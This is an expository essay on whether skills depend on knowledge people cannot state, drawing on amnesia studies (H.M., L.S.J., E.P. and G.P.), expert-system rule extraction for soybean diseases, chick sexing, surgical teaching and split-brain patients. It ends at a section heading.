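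The strongest reply is in Schwartz and Drayson's (2019) *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*. They accept that H.M. used the instructions. But he could do so by holding them in working memory, the short-term store that let him repeat six digits, and it is doubtful that something he lost within minutes counts as knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer say that skill needs a large and growing body of facts. Working memory cannot hold that much or keep it for that long, so the facts would have to be in long-term declarative memory, which the patients lack. If the patients are still skilled, skill does not require facts stored there.

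Stanley and Krakauer avoid this objection by denying that the patients are skilled, but their conclusion then depends on what they mean by "skill", and the evidence from amnesia does little to support it. Schwartz and Drayson similarly complain that arguments about language and ordinary concepts provide most of the support.

The instructions also cannot explain the improvement. H.M. needed to be told every day to trace the star, but he was better on the third day than on the first. Something else must have changed, and the change lasted although he remembered none of the practice. His case is therefore good evidence that a person can keep the results of practice without declarative memory of it, but poor evidence that a person can perform a task without knowing what the task is.

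Even H.M. sometimes remembered part of an instruction. He trained for ten days on a maze that he explored by touch, and the examiner began each session by asking him what the stylus was for. Before his 81st attempt he said it was for writing, but before his 91st he said it was "to trace the right route, making the fewest mistakes". He also remembered from the first day onwards that he had done the test before, although he thought he had made only a few attempts. Researchers therefore have to test for declarative memory of a task each time, rather than assume that an amnesic patient has none.

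Cavaco's loom task does not answer the question, because the patients heard verbal instructions and the experimenter corrected their missteps. A better test would require people to learn which action to choose, as two other patients, E.P. and G.P., did with pairs of objects. It would also check what they could say about their choices.

### L.S.J., who lost most facts but kept those tied to her skills

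L.S.J. was a professional artist, amateur musician and keen amateur pilot. In 2007 viral encephalitis destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus on both sides, along with other parts of her brain, mainly on the left. McDougle and colleagues tested her on several motor tasks, and her results support part of what Stanley and Krakauer say.

The researchers first asked her to move a small circle on a screen onto a larger one, but she kept forgetting the goal. When they replaced the circles with an aeroplane and a runway, she stopped forgetting it. Her old knowledge of flying had taken the place of repeated reminders. This suggests that a patient needs to know the goal but does not have to be told it again each time.

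In one task, the aeroplane moved as if in a mirror, so reaching to the left sent it to the right. Over three days L.S.J.'s aim improved by 23 degrees. Ten healthy people improved by an average of 27 degrees, so her result was well within the normal range. But when the researchers switched the mirroring off, the healthy people soon went back to reaching normally, while L.S.J. kept making mirrored movements.

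She did much worse when she had to learn arbitrary rules. In another task, she pressed keys to fly a helicopter across a grid. When the right-hand key moved it right and the left-hand key moved it left, she learned as well as healthy people. When the researchers assigned the directions arbitrarily to three keys, she succeeded once in 33 attempts and gave up. With six arbitrary keys, she never succeeded. McDougle and colleagues conclude that some motor learning does not need the medial temporal lobe, but that choosing actions flexibly often does. This fits Stanley and Krakauer's division between selecting an action and carrying it out precisely, as well as H.M.'s trouble with mazes, which required him to remember what to do at each point.

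Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014), in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, found that L.S.J. had lost general knowledge in every area they tested, from sport to famous paintings. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* reports that she could not name the composer of any of 61 well-known classical pieces, and did no better than chance when choosing from three names. She could not recall a single event from her life before the illness, and seemed unsure whether she had ever married, although she had been married for ten years.

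But she still knew many facts about her own skills. Lab Manager reports in *How a Woman with Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* that she no longer recognises a Van Gogh but can explain how to prepare a watercolour palette. She can say what the bridge of a viola is for, where to find a plane's rudder controls and how to keep the plane from stalling, although she cannot describe any trip she has taken.

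She can state these facts, so they are declarative knowledge. If the brain kept all facts in one system and all skills in another, damage to the system for facts should have affected her knowledge of the viola's bridge as much as her knowledge of composers. Facts a person uses while performing a skill may depend partly on the same brain regions as the skill. Or she may work the answers out by imagining herself playing or flying. She would then be turning procedural knowledge into words, which is hard to explain if the two systems are strictly separate. It is also hard to argue that she simply knew the surviving facts better to begin with, since a professional artist would have known Van Gogh's paintings very well.

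Her case does not cleanly test the theory that grew out of H.M.'s. He lost the ability to form new declarative memories but kept most of his old ones, whereas she lost much of her old knowledge, probably in part because her damage extends well beyond the medial temporal lobe. Asking her for facts about her skills that performing them does not reveal, such as what wood a viola's bridge is made of, could distinguish the two explanations. If she knew these too, she could not be working them out from imagined movements, which would strengthen the case that facts are stored together with the skills they serve.

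## Two patients who learned eight object pairs without knowing it

Tracing a star or weaving on a loom involves few decisions, because the person can see where to move next or follows a fixed routine. Stanley and Krakauer can therefore say that amnesic patients gain precision at these tasks without learning what to do. It is harder to say this about an experiment that Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire published in 2005. They trained two patients, E.P. and G.P., to choose between objects. Both had extensive damage to the medial temporal lobe and could not form new declarative memories.

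### Learning which object to pick

The researchers used 16 junk objects in eight fixed pairs. In each pair, the same object was always correct. On each trial, a patient saw one pair, picked an object and found out whether he was right. A session had 40 trials, five for each pair.

Monkeys with medial temporal damage learn such pairs normally, but people with amnesia had mostly done badly. Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, tested two severely amnesic patients, H.M. and P.N., on ten pairs, and both learned little or nothing. Healthy people learned the pairs quickly by deliberately remembering them. Hood and colleagues concluded that people, unlike monkeys, cannot learn this task by habit.

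L.S.J. gave up on three arbitrary keys after 33 attempts. Bayley and colleagues gave their patients much more practice. Healthy people learned the eight pairs in about three days. E.P. rose from 45% correct to 85% over 36 sessions and 1,440 choices, and G.P. rose from 55% to 92.5% over 28 sessions and 1,120 choices.

At the start of each session, neither man could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. Someone had to tell them what to do, as with H.M. and the star. But the instruction to choose one of two objects did not identify the correct one, so it cannot explain their improvement. The patients had learned something about which object to choose, even though they could not recall any of the training. Stanley and Krakauer could still reply that picking the right object from a pair is too narrow an ability to count as a skill.

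### Sorting the same objects

The patients' failure to describe the task is weak evidence that they had a different kind of knowledge, because a person can forget having had lessons and still know what they taught. Their slow learning is not decisive either, since a badly damaged declarative memory might need hundreds of repetitions.

The main evidence comes from a changed version of the task, in which Bayley and colleagues put all 16 objects in front of the patients and asked them to sort the correct ones from the incorrect ones. E.P. got 56.3% right, or 9 of the 16, and G.P. got 50%, the score expected from guessing. If their knowledge had carried over fully, E.P. would have sorted about 14 objects correctly and G.P. about 15.

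Declarative knowledge should survive this change. If a healthy woman remembers that the bottle opener was correct, she can pick it from a pair, put it in the right pile or tell someone about it over the telephone. Meeter, Radics and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic categorization*, list this ability to use one memory in several tasks among the marks of declarative memory. A weak declarative memory should be about equally unreliable in every format. With a habit, however, the sight of two objects might prompt a choice even though the patient has no fact about either object that he could use elsewhere.

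Sorting is also a fairer test than an interview because the patient sees the actual objects, does not have to describe anything, and is tested on the same information that his choices depend on. It therefore comes closer to meeting Shanks and St. John's two criteria than a question such as "How do you know which one to pick?"

Even so, it removes the pairs, puts many more objects in view, and requires the patient to judge each object instead of comparing two. By contrast, asking him to name the correct side aloud changes only his response, and giving the objects new partners changes only the comparison. E.P. and G.P. still succeeded with re-paired objects, which limits how rigid their knowledge can have been.

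To see why, suppose training gives each object a pull, and the patient takes whichever object pulls harder. In one pair, the correct object has a pull of 9 and the incorrect one 7. In another, the correct object has a pull of 4 and the incorrect one 2. The patient gets both pairs right. If the researchers swap the partners, he will correctly take 9 over 2 but wrongly take 7 over 4. Success after re-pairing therefore suggests that the correct objects generally pulled harder than the incorrect ones, whichever pair they came from.

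But in that case the patients had the information they needed for sorting. A patient who could tell how strongly each object attracted him could have put the eight strongest in one pile. E.P. and G.P. apparently could not use this information for a different kind of judgement. Their knowledge did extend to new combinations of familiar objects, so "rigid" is right for the sorting test but too strong as a general description.

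The two scores rule out a full transfer of what the patients had learned, but a test of 16 objects could have missed some weak knowledge. Someone with a true accuracy of 70% would score 9 or fewer about one time in six, if each object counts as a separate attempt.

### Forecasting the weather from cards

Two patients with similar damage cannot provide a double dissociation. To find one, researchers have relied on the weather-prediction task, which requires probabilistic classification learning. On each trial, one, two or three cards appear on a screen, and the person predicts sun or rain, then sees the answer. In the original task, the probabilities of sun for the four cards were 75%, 57%, 43% and 25%. Because the same cards can be followed by sun on one trial and rain on another, remembering a particular trial helps little.

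Knowlton, Squire and Gluck reported in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (1994) that amnesic patients learned three tasks of this kind at the same rate as healthy people for roughly the first 50 trials, going from 50% correct to about 65%, but that healthy people did better after that. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire showed the double dissociation in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (1996) by adding patients with Parkinson's disease, who failed at the task but remembered the training.

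Later work has made this contrast less sharp. Meeter and colleagues note in their review that patients with Parkinson's disease do learn the task, but more slowly than healthy people. Only three of the eight amnesic patients in the 1994 study had hippocampal damage confirmed by a brain scan.

Hopkins, Myers and colleagues (2004) therefore tested people who had become amnesic after their brains got too little oxygen, in *Impaired probabilistic category learning in hypoxic subjects with hippocampal damage*. Over 200 trials of the weather task, seven patients averaged 61.6% and seven healthy people 83.8%. In a second version, people guessed from a toy figure's hat, glasses, moustache and tie whether it wanted chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Eight patients averaged 59.8% and eight healthy people 76.8%, and the patients were already behind in the first 50 trials. In the last ten trials, however,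 they had nearly caught up, with 75% against 78%.

Several things could explain the disagreement with the 1994 study. Hopkins and colleagues made the cues slightly more reliable, at 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, which may have helped people who could memorise. Their participants were about 41 on average, whereas those in the earlier study were over 63, and older healthy people may do badly enough to hide a deficit in the patients. Lack of oxygen can also cause damage that does not show on a scan. But the simple claim that amnesia spares this kind of learning no longer holds.

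The task is also easier to put into words than its design suggests. Hopkins and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was the more likely outcome for those cards, whatever the weather turned out to be. By that standard, a person can score up to 90% with a rule anybody could state: say "sun" whenever one particular strong card appears, and "rain" whenever it does not. Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex tested 22 young adults on a version with cartoon sea animals in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (2022). Most relied mainly on the two strongest cues and turned to the weaker ones second. A good score is therefore poor evidence that someone has learned without awareness.

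In *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008), amnesic patients again learned like healthy people, but both groups also had good explicit knowledge of how the task worked. This seems to contradict the 1996 result, although the two findings may concern different kinds of memory. Knowlton and colleagues found that patients remembered the training episode poorly, but a patient can forget the session and still know that a certain card usually means rain.

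Better evidence for two ways of learning comes from healthy people. In an experiment that Meeter and colleagues describe, some people learned the weather task while doing a second, distracting task. They later predicted the weather as well as people who had concentrated, but a questionnaire showed that they knew less about the cards. Activity in the basal ganglia predicted their performance, whereas activity in the medial temporal lobe predicted the performance of those who had concentrated. Distraction reduced only what people could state, so this is still a single dissociation, but it does not depend on brain damage. Kalra (2025), in *Asking the right questions*, points out that patients can show only that a task is possible without a certain system, not that healthy people normally do it that way.

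### Sequences that amnesic patients do not learn

If amnesia spared all unconscious learning, patients should also do well on complicated material, as long as learning it doesn't require awareness. Researchers have tested this with a task in which a target appears at one of four positions on a screen and the person presses the matching key. The positions follow a repeating order, and people who have learned it respond faster than they do to a random order, often without having noticed any pattern.

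Amnesic patients can learn simple sequences of this kind, but *Dissociable neural systems of sequence learning* (Gheysen and Fias, 2012) reviews studies in which they did worse than healthy people on complex ones. In one study, by Tim Curran, the next position depended on the previous two. For example, position 3 followed by 1 might lead to 4, while 2 followed by 1 might lead to 3, so knowing only that the target was at 1 was not enough to predict where it would appear next.

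*Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* (Miller, Kennard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the healthy people in Curran's study could not recognise the sequence afterwards any better than chance. They had apparently learned it without awareness, yet the amnesic patients learned less of it than they did. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the medial temporal lobe handles conscious memories and other regions handle unconscious ones. Gheysen and Fias call that division too simple.

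The medial temporal lobe may be needed to learn combinations, whether or not the learner is aware of them. Results from the weather task offer some support. Most of Hopkins and colleagues' patients responded as if they had learned what each card meant when it appeared alone and were guessing when several appeared together. Healthy people more often used rules that covered the combinations.

The newest evidence is mixed. Miller and colleagues tested nine amnesic men whose damage was confined to the CA3 region of the hippocampus. The men could recognise a complex sequence when its items had moved among four positions, but not when they had all appeared in the same place. The researchers say this does not fit a general role for the hippocampus in learning complex sequences.

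An account based on combinations can explain why E.P. and G.P. learned the object pairs, since each object was always correct or always incorrect. It does not explain why they failed to sort the objects, because sorting also required only knowledge of single objects, and they had shown with the new pairs that they had this knowledge.

### Could one memory system explain both results?

Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki proposed a more radical alternative in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* (1998). They argued that amnesic patients might have the same memory system as everyone else, only less precise. They wanted to explain why patients can learn to categorise new patterns almost normally, yet are poor at recognising which patterns they have seen.

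In models of this type, a person stores individual examples and compares each new item with them. The similarity between two items falls with the distance d between them:

similarity = e^(−c·d)

where c is the sensitivity of memory. A high c means that only very close matches seem similar, while a low c blurs items together. Suppose c is 2 for a healthy person and 0.5 for a patient. An old item matches its own stored copy exactly, so its similarity is 1. A new item at distance 1 from that copy has a similarity of 0.14 for the healthy person and 0.61 for the patient. The old item therefore seems seven times as familiar as the new one to the healthy person, but less than twice as familiar to the patient, who will often confuse them.

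Both people must now decide which category the new item belongs to. Its distance is 1 from an example of category A and 6 from an example of category B. The chance of choosing A is the item's similarity to A divided by the sum of its similarities to A and B, which is almost 100% for the healthy person and 92% for the patient. The fault that ruins recognition barely affects categorisation, because the categories are much further apart than the individual items.

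Nosofsky and Zaki also produced the pattern in healthy people by testing them after different delays, which presumably made their memories less precise. The results closely matched those of amnesic and healthy groups in an earlier study. The same model predicted that patients would do as well as healthy people early in probabilistic classification and worse later.

E.P. seemed to be a counterexample, because in another study he categorised patterns nearly normally while his recognition was no better than chance. But *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* (1999) challenges that result. The researchers told healthy people that they had seen patterns flashed too briefly to notice, when in fact there had been none. These people could not recognise patterns they had never seen, but they categorised the test items quite well. They must have learned the category from the test itself,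 and E.P. could have done the same.

*Journey to the Center of the Category* (2001) reanalysed the categorisation results and supported the traditional view that people categorise items by comparing them with a typical member and recognise them by memorising examples. Smith (2008) offered evidence against five criticisms of unconscious category learning, including Nosofsky and Zaki's.

The eight object pairs avoid the problem with E.P.'s earlier result. A junk object's appearance doesn't reveal whether the researchers chose it as correct, so an untrained person can only guess. E.P. performed at chance at first, then improved over many weeks. His sorting result is also hard to explain with a single, blurred memory. If that memory was precise enough to get 85% of the pairs right, and still worked when the objects had new partners, it should have given him some success in sorting them. The single-system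 account would have to show that comparing two objects requires much less of memory than judging 16. That is possible, and hard to exclude with so few objects, but the difference in his performance between the two formats favours a separate kind of knowledge.

If other learners, including healthy people with a long-practised skill and language models, have knowledge like that of E.P. and G.P., the result predicts that they should fail when the question changes form, even though the answer depends on the same information. New combinations of familiar items may not be enough to cause this failure, since the patients coped with those. The new question has to call for a different kind of judgement. Learners who know the facts declaratively also have to be able to answer it, because otherwise the failure may only mean that the question is hard. For example, a fluent typist who could not fill in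 the letters on a blank drawing of a keyboard would fit the prediction, as long as someone who had memorised the layout from a chart could.

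## Plant pathologists' rules for soybean diseases and the difficulty of extracting expertise

E.P. and G.P. could not form new declarative memories, so nobody expected them to explain which objects were correct. But many experts without this impairment also struggle to say how they reach a judgement. From the 1960s onwards, this was a problem for computer scientists who wanted to put experts' knowledge into programs, because they first had to get the experts to state it. In one project, on soybean diseases, the researchers also had the experts' own diagnoses and could compare these with the rules the experts had stated.

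### Expert systems and their bottleneck

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) uses the term "expert system" for programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of a particular field. Such a program typically has a knowledge base, which contains rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion", and an inference engine, which applies the rules to a case. A person can read the rules but not a language model's weights.

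*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program that used 55 rules to diagnose lung disease from breathing tests. Under one rule, a patient probably had emphysema if the airways were obstructed, the lungs held at least 110% of the predicted volume of air, and two other measurements were abnormal. No medical textbook contained these rules. Engineers got them from one lung specialist in less than 50 hours, by working through 100 cases and showing the specialist where the rules gave wrong answers. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched the specialist's about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly the engineers defined agreement.

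Feigenbaum thought such programs got their power mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from their method of reasoning, so he called acquiring this knowledge the bottleneck in building them. Much of an expert's knowledge is private, he wrote, because the expert is unable, rather than unwilling, to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." He thought this was why doctors and scientists have to serve an apprenticeship. But he added that a second person can uncover this knowledge by painstakingly analyzing how the expert handles many specific problems, and that experts can sometimes do it themselves.

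Some causes of the bottleneck had little to do with skills that are hard to describe. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, points out that experts rarely have to explain themselves to someone who knows nothing about their field, so they take a lot for granted. Experts also had good reason not to cooperate once companies started building expert systems to replace some of their staff.

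### Two sets of rules for the same diseases

In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared two ways of getting rules from experts. The rules were for diagnosing soybean diseases from facts a grower could report, such as the month, the rainfall and the appearance of the leaves, stem and seeds.

For one set of rules, the researchers wrote down plant pathologists' own descriptions of how they make diagnoses. For the other, the pathologists only had to diagnose plants. A program took a few hundred of these cases and searched for combinations of conditions that picked out each disease. This is called induction, and the results are induced rules. The researchers then tried both sets on 340 cases. In 1983, Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, summarised the results:

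| | Stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules were not always what a pathologist would say. A natural description of purple seed stain is that the seeds are abnormal and purple and that the disease appears in September or October. The induced rule can be satisfied either by eight conditions, including purple seeds, or by just normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, whatever their color.

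### How the program scored a stated rule

The pathologists' descriptions did not fit a simple list of conditions, because some symptoms matter more than others. The researchers therefore divided each stated rule into significant conditions, which the disease should nearly always meet, and confirmatory ones, which only add support. A condition usually counts as 1 if the plant meets it and 0 if it does not, although some have values in between. The score is

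score = 0.8 × (average of the significant conditions) + 0.2 × (average of the confirmatory conditions)

Michalski and colleagues work through an example in which whole fields are affected in an August with normal rainfall and temperature. The leaves have mildew on their upper surface and spots without yellow halos, and some have fallen early. The stems are normal.

The rule for powdery mildew has three significant conditions: that it is August or September, that the leaves are abnormal, and that there is mildew on the upper surface. The plant meets all three. It meets only one of the two confirmatory conditions, because the temperature is high enough but the rainfall is not below normal. The score is

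0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

The rule for downy mildew has a longer list of significant conditions. The plant meets all of them except one, which is mildew on the lower surface. One condition, that the seeds should be mouldy in September or October, counts as met because it is August. The plant also meets one of the two confirmatory conditions, early leaf fall. The score is

0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79

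The 0.86 is six sevenths, although the rule as printed has eight significant conditions. Counting all eight would give 0.80 and the same ranking.

The program discards any disease that scores below 0.65, then lists the top one and any others within 0.2 of it. It therefore diagnoses powdery mildew and gives downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew had been on the lower surface, powdery mildew would have scored 0.64 and been discarded, and downy mildew would have scored 0.90.

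This scoring loses some of what the pathologists said. According to the same article, if any of the significant conditions for downy mildew is absent, the plant probably has something else. A trainee told this would nearly rule out downy mildew after seeing a clean lower leaf surface. The formula deducts only 0.11, because it averages the missing symptom with six others. In the powdery mildew rule, which has three significant conditions, one missing symptom lowers the score by 0.27. A disease with a long description can therefore stay near the top of the list without its most informative symptom. Michalski and colleagues also tried two stricter formulas, in which a single unmet condition reduces a group's score to zero, but averaging gave the best results for the stated rules overall.

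### What the 340 cases measure

In this experiment, a diagnosis counted as correct if the program agreed with the pathologists. The 71.8% therefore measures how well the experts' rules reproduced their own judgements, and it seems to show a large gap between how they explained diagnosis and how they did it. If different pathologists supplied the rules and the diagnoses, however, some of the gap may be disagreement between colleagues.

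Most of the shortfall was in ranking. The stated rules put the wrong disease first, or offered no diagnosis, in about 96 of the 340 cases, but in about 85 of those the right disease was still on the list. The pathologists had described the symptoms well enough to narrow the field to about three diseases and miss the right one only about 11 times. The program lacked a good way to choose among the three. That choice depends on how much each symptom should count, and the researchers had assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for every rule. We cannot tell from the scores whether the pathologists were unable to say how much each symptom mattered or the formula was a poor representation of what they said.

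The program that induced rules also had an advantage, because it received the correct diagnoses for its training cases and could look for whatever separated the diseases in those records. A pathologist who describes purple seed stain is more likely to think about the disease itself than about how it differs from the others. PUFF's specialist saw the rules fail and helped to correct them. The soybean comparison would be fairest if the pathologists had also checked their rules against the program's training cases and corrected them.

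The 97.6% accuracy shows that the recorded symptoms contain enough information to reproduce the pathologists' diagnoses, but not that the pathologists use the induced rules. An expert diagnosing purple seed stain, for example, probably considers whether the seeds are purple. In 1986 *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application*, by Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, gave another reason for caution. They induced rules for predicting whether breast cancer would return, then cut them from 41 combinations of conditions to two. The shortened rules were right 68% of the time, at least as often as the full set, while five specialists averaged 64%. If such different rules can predict equally well, accuracy is poor evidence that a doctor follows either set.

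Some of the stated rules may also have contained plain mistakes. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passes on notes from Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who tried to repeat the soybean test around 1990 and found problems with two stated rules. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in her data had above-normal rainfall. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the stated rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. Two versions of the data supported different rules, so the error could be in the stated rule or in the data.

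However, her data differed from the original data. In 144 cases they listed a normal stem for a plant whose stem had toppled over, probably because of a coding error, and she could not reproduce the published results even for simple rules. Her check therefore cannot be used to determine how much the mistakes reduced the stated rules' performance in 1980. But a reversed sign in a rule about rainfall is someone's mistake, unrelated to knowledge that experts cannot put into words.

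### A minute's instruction in sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, and professional chick sexers can sort about 1,000 an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that the sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick's rear end and simply see that it is male or female.

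Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested whether a simple rule could replace some of this skill. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 pictures. He circled a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. The researchers then noticed that the bead bulges in males and is flat or curves inwards in females. When they showed Carlson sketches of the two shapes, he agreed that this was the difference.

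They put this into a one-page instruction sheet with drawings, which took about a minute to read, and gave it to half of a group of 36 novices. The instructed novices improved from 60.5% to 84% correct on the pictures. Those who looked at the pictures twice without instruction fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals scored 72%.

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that there was no such relationship. This is better evidence about the experts' method than accuracy alone, because a rule that worked in a quite different way would probably produce mistakes on different pictures.

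A minute of instruction did not make the novices experts. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures. With a live chick, they can adjust the pressure of their fingers to see the bead better. When the researchers weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals scored 84% and the instructed novices 90%, both well below what professionals achieve at work. The sexers said they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy but two to six years to reach their best, mainly because they had to learn the rare types one by one. The rule covers the common cases, and much of a professional's remaining knowledge may consist of remembered examples.

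The sexers could also say more than their reputation suggests. They told the researchers that they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of them remembered seeing simple diagrams like the researchers' in training, so they had probably never had to state the contrast in general terms. But Carlson could point to the right place in a drawing and recognise the rule when he saw it. E.P. could choose the correct object from a pair but could not sort the same objects into two piles. Carlson could still use his knowledge when the form of the question changed, so it looks more like declarative knowledge that nobody had asked him for in the right way.

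### Steps that surgeons leave out when they teach

An expert may also describe a method correctly but incompletely. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), three surgeons with a reputation as outstanding teachers taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers filmed them, asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and let them afterwards add anything they had missed. An interviewer then went through the recordings with each surgeon and asked detailed questions about what they did and decided, a method known as cognitive task analysis. The researchers used the answers to compile a list of 26 essential steps and a separate list of decisions.

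While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps but had explained how to perform only 26% to 50%. They had described 25% to 43% of the decisions. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that experts have "literally lost access" to parts of what they do. They draw on research by David Feldon, their co-author Richard Clark and others, who argue that long practice makes steps automatic and turns declarative knowledge into procedural knowledge. Experiments on letter arithmetic test that claim more directly, and golfers' poor memory of their own putts also fits it.

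The study does not support so strong a conclusion, because the list of missing steps came from the same three surgeons, who between them could state every step once someone asked the right questions. They may have left out some steps, such as obtaining the patient's consent or lubricating the instrument, because they seemed obvious. Surgeons may also work differently. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues used the same kind of interview for basic surgical skills and found that each surgeon omitted 27 to 40% of the steps on average, but all three surgeons agreed on only 30 to 48% of the steps for any skill. A surgeon who "omits" a step may not perform it or may not count it as separate.

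*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much the questions help. Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the throat that lets a patient breathe. The researchers compared the experts' explanations with a master list of steps, which also drew on interviews with three other surgeons. While teaching, the experts explained how to perform only 13% of the physical actions. In later interviews, they described 44% of all the steps without help and 66% with prompting. The remaining third may include knowledge the experts could not express, as well as other surgeons' habits.

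The recovered steps were also useful to learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to the usual cricothyrotomy lesson or to one based on interviews with six experts. The group given the interview-based lesson scored 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the procedure on a model, compared with 15.14 for the group given the usual lesson. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new lesson, because the checklist for marking the learners came from the same interviews. The two groups did not differ significantly on a test of what they knew about the procedure.

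### Does some expertise remain beyond words?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known explanation for what experts leave unsaid. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and his main example was that we can recognise a face among a thousand without being able to say how. In his view, experts are poor at listing the many details they rely on because their skill depends on attending to something else. Someone driving in a nail feels the hammer's handle in the palm but attends to the nail. A pianist who starts to watch their own fingers may have to stop playing.

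Polanyi's account allows someone else to identify the details, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with the bead. Vlaanderen, who also uses the idea, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that cannot be represented at all, but then says that experts can put it into words when someone asks about it explicitly or when they are working on a relevant problem. These two claims are easy to confuse, but only knowledge that no question could elicit would permanently limit expert systems.

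The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued for such a limit in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They thought that beginners follow rules, whereas experts have seen so many cases that they respond to a new situation as a whole, by its similarity to earlier ones. An expert who has to give rules falls back on the ones they learned as a beginner. On this view, engineers cannot extract the rules behind an expert's judgement because there are none, and a program built from stated rules should be no better than competent.

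The stated soybean rules fit that prediction, and so does the sexers' habit of matching rare chicks to remembered types. PUFF does not fit it well, since its rules came from an expert and matched that expert's judgments on nearly all the new cases. The bead rule does not fit either, because the sexers had not learned it as beginners, yet it brought novices' answers close to the sexers' answers, including their mistakes. But both tasks are narrow, and the Dreyfuses could reply that their claim is about skills such as nursing or driving, where nobody can list the relevant facts in advance.

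Doyle (1984), in *Expert Systems Without Computers Or Theory and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most practical reply. He compares building an expert system to training an apprentice who explains every step. The expert states some rules, the apprentice applies them to a case and usually gets it wrong, and the expert examines the apprentice's reasoning and corrects the rules. They repeat this until the apprentice is competent. A computer suits the role because it has no common sense. A human apprentice uses common sense to fill gaps in a rule without noticing, so neither the apprentice nor the expert finds out that the rule was incomplete.

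Doyle's evidence comes from a 1980 workshop, where two experts arrived with thorough documentation of their own expertise. Several teams of engineers turned it into working prototypes within a couple of days. Doyle thought the two experts were unusual in their motivation but probably not in their ability to explain what they knew. Two volunteers are too few to show that, but his method suggests a better version of the soybean experiment, in which the pathologists would see every case their rules got wrong and revise the rules until the score stopped rising. If the revised rules reached 97%, the original gap would have come mostly from how the researchers asked for the rules and scored them. If they stayed at 75% while the induced rules still did much better on new cases, that would be much stronger evidence that the pathologists knew something they could not state.

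## Split-brain patients who explain actions whose cause they did not see

The surgeons and chick sexers left things out of their accounts, but most of what they said was true. Some people who have had an operation for epilepsy give a fluent, specific, but false reason for something they have just done. Psychologists can be sure the reason is false because they arranged the cause of the action themselves and showed it to only one half of the patient's brain.

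### Showing a picture to one hemisphere

The corpus callosum is a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the left and right hemispheres. Seizures can spread through it, so surgeons sometimes cut it when drugs fail to control them. People who have had this operation are called split-brain patients. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that these patients seem ordinary in daily life and say they feel unchanged. The effects of the surgery appear mainly in tests that confine information to one hemisphere.

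These tests rely on the brain's crossed wiring. While a person looks steadily at a dot, anything to its left goes first to the right hemisphere, and anything to its right goes first to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) sat a patient about a metre from a screen and flashed words to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to move his eyes and bring the word into the other half of his view.

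In a healthy person, the corpus callosum passes the information to the other hemisphere almost at once. A split-brain patient can name a spoon that appears to the right of the dot. If it appears to the left, he typically says he saw nothing, yet he can pick out a spoon with his left hand.

Touch gives similar results. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, TJ, who said she felt nothing when researchers put an object in her left hand. The hand was not numb, since she could use the thumb of the same hand to show where they had touched one of her fingers, and she made no mistakes in 26 trials across her two hands. When she had to show the matching place on the other hand, she was right in only 4 of 30 trials, no better than guessing.

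### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

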